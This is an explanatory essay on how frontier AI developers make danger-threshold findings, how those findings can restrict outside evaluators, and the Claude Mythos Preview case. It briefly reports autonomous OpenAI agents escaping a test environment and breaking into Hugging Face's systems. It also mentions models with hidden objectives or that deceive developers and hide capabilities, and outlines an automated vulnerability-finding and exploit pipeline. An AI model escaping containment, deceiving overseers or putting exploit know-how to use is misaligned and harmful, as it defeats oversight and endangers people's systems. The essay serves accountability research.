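# When AI Developers Decide That a Model Is Too Dangerous for Outsiders to Test

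## How a company's danger finding can shut out its critics

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, test each new one for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. The company usually designs the tests, runs them and interprets the results. If it concludes that a model is dangerous, it may add filters, tighten its security or decide not to release the model to the public. It may also deny access to academics and independent testing groups, who could otherwise check whether the company was right.

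A company that bars outsiders from testing a model it considers too dangerous may be acting with great care. But the restriction also makes it hard for outsiders to check the company's claim that the model is dangerous.

### Capability thresholds and threshold findings

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says it must take stronger precautions. Developers set out these thresholds, and what follows when a model reaches one, in published policies called frontier safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of them have capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework had two for biological and chemical weapons. A model counts as "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat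 than the tools available in 2021 did. It counts as "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and during development for a Critical one.

A threshold finding is the decision that a model has, has not, or may have reached a threshold. Developers often conclude only that it may have. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter protections than any earlier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the company's tests had produced no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but that the company could not rule out finding such evidence with further testing. This kind of finding is honest when the evidence is thin, but it is also the hardest to contest, because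 a critic cannot just point to the lack of proof and has to show that the danger can be ruled out.

A developer can be wrong in either direction about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. It over-declares when it finds a crossing that the evidence does not support, and under-declares when it fails to find one that the evidence does support.

### What outsiders need in order to check

An outside evaluator is a person or body, neither owned nor governed by the developer, that tests a model or the developer's practices. What an evaluator can learn depends on its access, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts into several levels. An evaluator using the public product sees only what the filters let through, and query limits can leave too few results for sound statistics. A version with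 fewer safeguards gives a better view of what the model can do. The extreme case is a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse harmful requests. Access to model internals ranges from the probabilities behind each word of an answer to the model's full internal activity and permission to retrain it. Access to company records includes the developer's own test results, its training data and the details of its safeguards.

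These differences can decide the outcome of a test. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an exercise in which researchers had to find a hidden objective in a model. A team with the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) found it, while a team that could only send queries did not. Goyal, Cen and Ho also trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each one could see. Access to internals was decisive for catching a developer passing off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. More queries and computing power helped more in estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently. Neither task tested for dangerous capability, so the results don't show how much access such a test needs, but they are evidence against any single rule about how much access is enough.

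Charnock's group also say that better access should reduce both false negatives, where a dangerous ability goes unnoticed, and false positives, because evaluators with more time and context can rerun a test that seemed to show danger. Critics of the industry tend to leave out the second benefit. Evaluators often lack that time. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

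### Three decisions that often arrive together

When a company announces that a model is too dangerous to release, it has usually made three decisions: whether the model is dangerous, whether to release it, and which researchers may test it. These decisions need not go together. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, so an uncertain finding affected the timing. The same article describes an Anthropic model that the company used heavily internally but had no plans to release. That decision did not rest on a danger finding, since Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions never meant for the public.

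Companies' decisions about outside testers can also go unchecked. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Those terms were narrow, but they were negotiated. Other researchers risk losing access under companies' standard terms of service. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that these terms often prohibit safety research, so a person who probes a public model risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for a safe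 harbor, a promise that good-faith testers would face neither.

This concern is narrower than a general complaint about secrecy because it arises only when a developer's finding that a model is dangerous also determines who may test it. A developer could find a model dangerous and keep it from the public, but still let a university biosecurity group examine it in a locked room.

### The argument in premises

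1. The developer holds most of the evidence about whether its model has reached a threshold.
2. The developer gains or loses by the finding.
3. The developer chooses which outsiders may test the model, and on what terms.
4. A finding of danger gives the developer a respectable reason to refuse them.
5. So a developer that finds its model dangerous can control the evidence that could refute the finding.

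The first premise has good support. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) write that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it difficult for third parties to verify that a model has crossed a threshold. They add that thresholds nobody can compare or audit let a company justify almost any access policy while claiming to meet the same commitments as its competitors. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) had made a related objection in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* when Google reported that one of its Gemini models was nearing a threshold. They welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that Google alone had chosen how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do about it.

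Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) spelled out the third premise in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, arguing that whoever grants access has a "de-facto veto" over any scrutiny. For outsiders to be independent, they wrote, the developer must give up some control over who the scrutinizers are, who pays them, which questions they ask, what access they get, and what happens to their results. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, published the same year, concluded from interviews with researchers and a review of published work that lack of access frequently limits research and that different fields need quite different kinds of access. It proposed a research API, a controlled connection through which approved outsiders could study a model without receiving a copy of it. Developers still have the veto, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler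 and colleagues, 2026) reports that when they give assessors non-public information, they usually do so under one-off contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

The fourth premise varies most from case to case because it depends on whether governments, journalists and customers accept danger as a reason to exclude testers as well as the public. The conclusion is only about what a developer can do. The fact that an exclusion benefits a company is no evidence that the company wanted it for that reason. A developer's control is also rarely complete, because employees can speak out, governments can demand to examine the model, and outsiders can test a rival's model of similar ability once it is published.

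### Incentives to declare too much and too little

Overstating a model's danger can promote the model as well as exclude critics. A model that can find software flaws for an attacker can find them for a paying customer, so a warning about the first ability also advertises the second. This differs from tobacco, where a company had nothing to gain by exaggerating the harm. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts also attributed such limited releases to marketing and hype, though most agreed that the cyber danger was real. Altman's remark shows how a competitor may interpret a warning, but not why Anthropic gave it.

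A developer can save money by under-declaring a model's dangers, because if it finds no threshold crossed, it avoids the cost and delay of safeguards. Anderljung's group pointed to the tobacco companies, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years, and warned that AI developers would face similar incentives. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues give a more recent example, a New York policy on AI that let the regulated firms judge for themselves whether it covered them. They cite research suggesting that such a policy can fail through widespread "null compliance". The parallel is imperfect, since those firms were deciding whether a rule applied to them, and some may have been right that it did not.

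There is also a competitive reason to keep quiet, which Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, works out in a formal model. A laboratory has found proof of a hazard. If it warns the public, defenders can act and everyone's risk of an accident falls, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. The laboratory warns when

*k* ≤ *b* − *Kx*,

where *k* is the cost of preparing the warning, *b* what the laboratory gains from it, *x* the added chance that the rival accelerates, and *K* the loss if it does. *K* is larger for a laboratory with a valuable lead. Take invented figures, with *b* at 10 and *x* at one half. A laboratory that would lose 6 warns whenever the cost is 7 or less, and one that would lose 14 warns only when the cost is 3 or less. The most advanced laboratories therefore stay silent most often. Ding assumes that every warning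 comes with verifiable proof, so false alarms cannot occur in the model. It explains under-declaring and leaves open how often anyone over-declares.

### The developer's case

Developers have serious reasons to limit testing. Anderljung's group, who wanted more scrutiny, conceded that wider access raises the risk of irreversible proliferation, through theft of the model or the spread of knowledge about how to build one. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to mount a cyberattack, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may carry one company's secrets to another. They think leaks are unlikely and list ordinary precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire, logs of who opened which file, and reading rooms on company premises. These precautions protect weights and documents well, but they work less well when the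 danger lies in the model's answers, because a tester who obtains a working attack can remember it.

Delay also does harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that sound policy must weigh benefits as well as risks, and that AI far beyond human ability could bring cures for all diseases. If he is right, any delay means the deaths of some people whom an earlier release would have saved. The same reasoning applies less strongly to a single model that speeds up drug research or finds flaws in hospital software, because it offers much less than superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the related point that regulators often lack the information they need to decide well.

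The objection that outside testing causes delay is strongest when the tests must finish before a release. It is much weaker once the developer has decided to withhold the model, because testing then holds up very little. Withholding the model does not weaken the objection about leaks, which is the better reason for keeping testers out.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented. Suppose outsiders think 30% of new models are dangerous, or 300 of every 1,000. A careful developer declares 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones to be dangerous. A loose developer also declares 90% of the dangerous models to be dangerous, but does the same for 60% of the safe ones.

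| | Careful developer | Loose developer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models declared dangerous | 270 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Harmless models declared dangerous | 70 of 700 | 420 of 700 |
| Chance that a declared model is dangerous | 270 of 340, or 79% | 270 of 690, or 39% |

The careful developer's declaration should raise outsiders' estimate that the model is dangerous from 30% to 79%. The loose developer's should raise it only to 39%, although both announcements may use the same words. Outsiders who think the developer is equally likely to be careful or loose should end up at 52%. They should also raise their estimate that the developer is loose to about 67%, because loose developers declare danger more often. To do better, they would need access to check past declarations.

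Economists call this kind of problem Bayesian persuasion. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) gives the examples of a prosecutor who chooses which evidence to seek and a producer who chooses which tests to perform. Some exaggeration can succeed even when the audience reasons perfectly. Suppose outsiders accept a restriction whenever they think the model is at least as likely to be dangerous as harmless. A developer can then restrict all 300 dangerous models and 300 harmless ones, about 43% of the harmless total, and still be believed, because half of the 600 restricted models are dangerous.

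Whether a developer benefits from over-declaring danger depends on how likely it is to be caught. Suppose a false declaration brings a gain of 10, which the developer keeps even if caught, and exposure brings a loss of 50 in fines, lost contracts or reputation. Over-declaring then benefits the developer on average if the chance of detection is below 20%. At 10%, for example, the expected loss is 5, while at 25% it is 12.5, which exceeds the gain.

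However, a developer's declaration can itself lower the chance of detection. If outside testers would expose a false finding 25% of the time, but only 10% of the time once shut out, then a declaration that shuts them out makes over-declaring worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. Raising the penalty could offset this, but at 10% detection the penalty would have to exceed 100 to deter over-declaring. If it also applied to honest mistakes, a cautious developer with uncertain results would have reason to say nothing.

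Four safeguards address the problem more directly. Published criteria, fixed before testing begins, give outsiders a standard for judging the developer's evidence. Outside adjudication lets someone other than the developer rule on a disputed finding or a refused request for access. Regulatory review lets a public authority demand the evidence and reach its own conclusion. An access floor would set in advance a minimum level of access for outside evaluators that no threshold finding could reduce. A standard called AEF-1 lists minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, these include enough technical access to assess the characteristics under test.

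## Who decides a threshold is crossed under published safety frameworks

A published framework lets outsiders compare a developer's finding with what the company said earlier. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation but says the law leaves unclear what a violation is. The European Union has its own rules on what frameworks must contain.

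How much a framework constrains a developer depends on how precisely it describes the danger and on who decides whether a particular model fits that description.

### Three descriptions of one danger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all set a threshold for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) sets its lower threshold at systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, as quoted in METR's comparison of frameworks. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording, quoted in the same comparison, a model reaches the threshold if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add "expected harm at severe scale". Google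 DeepMind issued a revised framework in April 2026.

None of these thresholds contains a number. Suppose novices complete 30% of a laboratory protocol with a model's help and 20% with a search engine. Readers will disagree about whether that is significant help. OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, so it would have to work out how the novices would have done with a search engine that had no AI built in. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the answer also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, which no laboratory trial measures. The same result could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

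Anthropic acknowledges that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its first policy, in 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. That reason is fair, and the change probably improved its assessments, but it also removed the only part of the process that an outsider could have rerun.

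Some of the newer wording is more exact. Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns a well-funded team that could use a model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Outsiders can learn a good deal from this about what worries the company, but very little about which test result would show that a model had crossed the threshold. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

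### From test result to decision

Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues criticize the draft, and trusted outsiders usually comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board and whose members hold no stake in the company. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from competitors' models.

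The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not tell whether to agree with it. In this case, a finding of danger gives outsiders more access, the reverse of the problem described in the previous section. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval, and they may not have a financial interest in the company. They receive a nearly unredacted report and some answers to their questions, but the policy does not entitle them to test the model. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, and they may publish anything except confidential information.

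A biological finding does not trigger such a review, though the trust can ask for one. In August, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust had not asked for a review of that month's report, and thought it should next time. At the lower biological threshold, Anthropic plans to exempt trusted users from its filters, which amounts to a trusted access program on the company's terms. The policy does not reserve any of these exemptions for evaluators.

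Anthropic employees who suspect a breach of the company's policy can report it, anonymously if they wish. About once a year, the company commissions a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. An outside biologist who disagrees with a finding can publish an objection, but the policy doesn't appoint anyone to rule on it.

Decisions under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follow a similar chain. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI brings in third-party testers when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, so the company that makes the finding also decides whether anyone else can examine it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate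 document on its legal obligations, but it still described the older framework as "the foundation" of its approach.

Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework, an internal governance body had to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release of a model that had reached a threshold. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a section on governance. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises other parts of the update but calls this section thin, and criticizes the company for still relying on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders. On its website, Google DeepMind commits to involving external parties "where required or appropriate", which gives little recourse to an evaluator the company has turned away.

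### Anthropic's ASL-3 activation in May 2025

ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3, Anthropic's name for a set of security measures and limits on use. The company first activated it on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 after the inconclusive tests mentioned earlier. The relevant threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its wording was nearly the same as that of the current lower biological threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then in force, required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. Anthropic had done so for earlier models but could not for Opus 4.

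The safeguards included classifiers (smaller models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones), rewards for people who found ways around them, and tighter protection of the model's weights. Opus 4 went on public sale, so critics could still test most of what it did, but they no longer had an unfiltered view of the abilities that had caused the alarm. For example, the classifiers would interfere with a biologist testing whether the model could help a novice make a weapon.

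Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had allowed it to replace the full safeguards with access controls and monitoring for safety testing and for sufficiently trusted users. In plans on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) said it would consider applicants' "overall trustworthiness" and how beneficial their purpose was. The ASL-3 rules therefore allowed Anthropic to admit evaluators, but Anthropic decided which ones were trustworthy, and a critic had no way to contest a refusal.

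Anthropic had also changed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the activation. The amendment of 14 May removed the requirement to stop theft by sophisticated insiders and by insiders under pressure from a state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a method for bypassing the filters was more likely to lead to this than theft was. The argument is reasonable within limits, and the timing does not prove anything about motive. Still, a standard does not constrain a developer much if the developer can change it shortly before applying it. Outsiders know about the change because Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with a change log, which is a benefit of making the policy public.

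### Why "cannot rule out" is sound and hard to refute

"Cannot rule out" is a sensible rule for adding safeguards, because in some cases proof that a model is dangerous would come only with an attack. Suppose unneeded safeguards do 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous model without them does 200 (both figures are invented). Safeguards are then worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 200, or 0.5%, so a developer that is 95% sure its model is harmless should still add them.

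A developer that announces "we cannot rule it out" may therefore still think the model is probably safe. Journalists and customers may hear a much stronger claim.

A little arithmetic shows how much work it takes to refute such a finding. Imagine a test in which a model attempts a dangerous task 20 times and fails every time. A model that succeeds on 14% of attempts would still produce 20 straight failures about one time in twenty, so by the usual 95% standard the test rules out only success rates above roughly 14%. Suppose the threshold lies lower:

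| Success rate to rule out | Consecutive failures needed |
|---|---|
| 14% | 20 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Running 299 attempts is manageable if each takes a few minutes of computing, but infeasible if each requires a novice to spend weeks in a laboratory, especially when the evaluator has less than a week before release. Even 299 failures would cover only the methods the evaluator tried. The developer could reply, perhaps correctly, that a better prompt or some retraining would bring out the ability.

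A developer's claim that its model cannot do something dangerous is far easier to disprove than a claim that it can, because a single convincing demonstration is enough. Outside testing is therefore better at catching developers that understate their models' dangerous capabilities than those that overstate them, even when evaluators have good access.

Developers have started to use the same standard when the stakes are higher, as OpenAI did with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI explained that it had reached its conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. Acting quickly is good when the danger may be real, but outsiders had only the company's summary of the evidence for a finding at the framework's highest level.

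Anthropic has acknowledged that ruling out a threshold increasingly depends on subjective judgment. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said the decision required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A developer could make such findings easier to contest by stating, before it tests a model, which results would be enough to show that the model has not crossed the threshold. Critics could then check the finding against those criteria. Uncertainty about a model's abilities is a much better reason to apply filters for the general public than to turn evaluators away, since reducing that uncertainty requires further testing.

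### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented complaint about a developer doing too little concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. In the system card, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) quoted a post on X in which Sam Altman called it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity on the company's framework. Altman's post suggests that OpenAI had found that the model reached the threshold, whereas the system card describes the classification as a precaution.

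Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with High cyber capability, to guard against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing the model without those safeguards. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

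OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and pointed out that it had clarified the rule in the system card.

OpenAI declared the cyber threshold reached, or at least acted as if it had been, so this isn't a plain case of under-declaring. The disputed finding was the one on autonomy. OpenAI had chosen caution when it was unsure about hacking, but on autonomy it relied on its own judgment that the model lacked the ability, and so avoided the additional safeguards. Both findings may have been correct. Outsiders could run long tasks on the released model and form a view, but without an agreed measure of long-range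 autonomy they could not show that OpenAI had put the threshold in the wrong place.

The episode is good evidence for publishing frameworks, because a small group with no inside access compared a company's rule with its conduct and made a serious legal allegation within days. It also shows the risk of letting a company interpret its own rule. OpenAI settled the ambiguity in its own favor, in a document it published with the model. It would have been better to amend the framework before the release and follow the stricter reading until then.

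### When an outside reviewer saw the evidence

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closest to being numerical. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal AI progress in one year, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. For example, if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of AI training grows by a factor of 9, so two years' progress in one would multiply it by 81.

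METR has used private material to check Anthropic's reasoning on this subject more than once. Its first review (METR, 2026), published in May, covered Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research, but found that the report did not establish this. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR judged the sample too small and the questions too coarse. It also discovered that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which a reader of the public report would have been unlikely to find. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

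The next disagreement was over whether the models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private report. On the illustrative baseline above, that factor means about 76-fold growth in a year, while the threshold requires 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it.

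METR could have this argument only because Anthropic had published a numerical threshold and then shown METR the data. Nobody could calculate how close a model was to "significantly" helping a novice. Even with a number, the two sides still had to judge how much of the speedup came from AI and how much from more staff and computing power. Anthropic had also revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date that the report covered, to clarify that AI merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes would not count.

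The finding changed on 10 November, when Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. A good argument for counting expectations is that by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But the filing does not identify the future models or how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

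Outsiders can check past data for errors such as a miscounted answer, but a forecast gives them much less to check, especially when the developer keeps it confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other developers, which is plausible and, if correct, also a safety concern. The public therefore has to rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, since METR did not make the models, but readers still cannot check the reasoning.

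The terms of such reviews vary. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a lighter review of another part of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Even an unused veto can matter, because a reviewer who knows about it may write more gently. Anthropic's rules for a full external review are better on this point, since they protect only confidential information.

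### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI compared the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and gave each company a percentage on each one, supporting every score with quotations and reasons. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

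Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall can't be blamed on the field being new. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

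The frameworks scored poorly on independent oversight. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a position in detail. Many of the frameworks lacked even these internal checks, which are a weaker safeguard than validation by an outsider.

The scores have limits, most of which Stelling's group acknowledges. They measure whether a commitment appears in writing, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it, and the scoring involved subjective judgment. The benchmark is also demanding, because aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. Some of the documents have since changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the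 next capability level. Since February 2026 the company has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers pause, the least careful will set the pace. But a rule that depends on what competitors do is harder for an outsider to enforce.

Published criteria work best when they make concrete commitments. An outsider can see whether the company published its Risk Report on time, disclosed its redactions, released the model without a required safeguard, or rewrote a rule shortly before applying it. Outsiders mostly can't check the threshold finding this way, because it depends on whether help was "significant", whether the tests brought out everything the model could do, and how much doubt is acceptable. Exact numbers would leave less room for judgment, as in the dispute over 1.97,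 but only for evaluators the developer had already let in.

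## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld on its developer's own finding

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic had found the model unusually good at discovering vulnerabilities (security flaws in software) and building exploits (working attacks that use those flaws). The company gave it to a limited group of organizations for defensive work, in a program called Project Glasswing. Everyone else had to judge the danger mainly from what Anthropic and its chosen testers published.

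### Who received the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organizations, which it did not name. It offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

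Anthropic chose organizations that build or maintain critical software because, it reasoned, their systems make up much of what attackers could target. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through an existing program. In the announcement, Anthropic did not explain how it would choose between applicants or provide a way to appeal a refusal. It also offered no comparable route to academics, independent testers or security companies that wanted to check the claims. Partners had to use the model for cybersecurity only, so they could not use their access to study, for example, how much the model helps with biology.

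Anthropic kept the model off the market but let outside evaluators of its choosing test it. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that METR, several government organizations and the research group Epoch AI examined the model before release. Anthropic also promised to show some external reviewers the redacted passages of a separate report, on the risk that the model might act against its users' or developers' wishes, and to ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

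### The evidence Anthropic offered

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for software vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file by how likely it was to contain one. Separate copies of the model then started on different files, ran the program to test their suspicions and wrote reports. Another copy reviewed the reports and discarded the trivial ones. Human specialists checked the most severe remaining findings before Anthropic told the software's maintainers.

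Anthropic said it had used this method to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. About a thousand runs, costing under $20,000 in total, turned up this flaw and several dozen other findings.

Anthropic's comparisons with its earlier models are more informative than the anecdotes. In one test, the models tried to crash about a thousand open-source projects through roughly 7,000 entry points, and the researchers graded the crashes on five levels. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

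The figure that attracted most attention came from tests on the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. According to the system card, each trial in this test started from one of 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox 147. Mythos Preview tried each category five times, making 250 trials, so 181 successes would be a rate of 72%. The researchers gave it Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally stops malicious code from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited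 one.

The test is good evidence that the model builds exploits far more reliably than its predecessor, but much weaker evidence about attacks on ordinary Firefox users, because the test ran without the sandbox. Carlini and colleagues separately describe a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandbox, but that is one case without a success rate.

Anthropic could not publish most of its findings, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published hashes, short digital fingerprints of the documents they were keeping secret. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so that anyone could check it against its fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic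 had the document in April, but not how many worthless reports the model had also produced, because Anthropic chose which documents to fingerprint.

### A release judgment outside the framework

Many readers would assume that a company withholding a model as too dangerous had found that it crossed a threshold in its safety framework. Anthropic ruled this out in a footnote to the system card, where it wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its findings under that policy were these:

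| Danger | Anthropic's finding for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Hard to be confident either way; filters in place as a precaution |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Threshold not reached |
| Automated AI research | Threshold not reached, with less confidence than for any earlier model |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold in the policy |

Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low overall. It thought, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it sold the model to everyone. It withheld the model because of the cyber results. This was a separate judgment that its framework neither required nor defined.

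A framework should allow a company to be more careful than its own rules require. But without a cyber threshold, outsiders had no published criterion for checking the decision, and they could not tell which result would end the restriction. Anthropic said that it first needed safeguards able to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, but it did not say how well they would have to work.

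The framework does require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changes its risk analysis when it releases one "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report. The system card contains such a discussion, but the essay *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company did not publish one when the policy required it. The essay infers that Anthropic considered the model publicly deployed by 7 April. According to the company's announcement, many partners had already been using it for several weeks by then.

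### Anthropic's reasons

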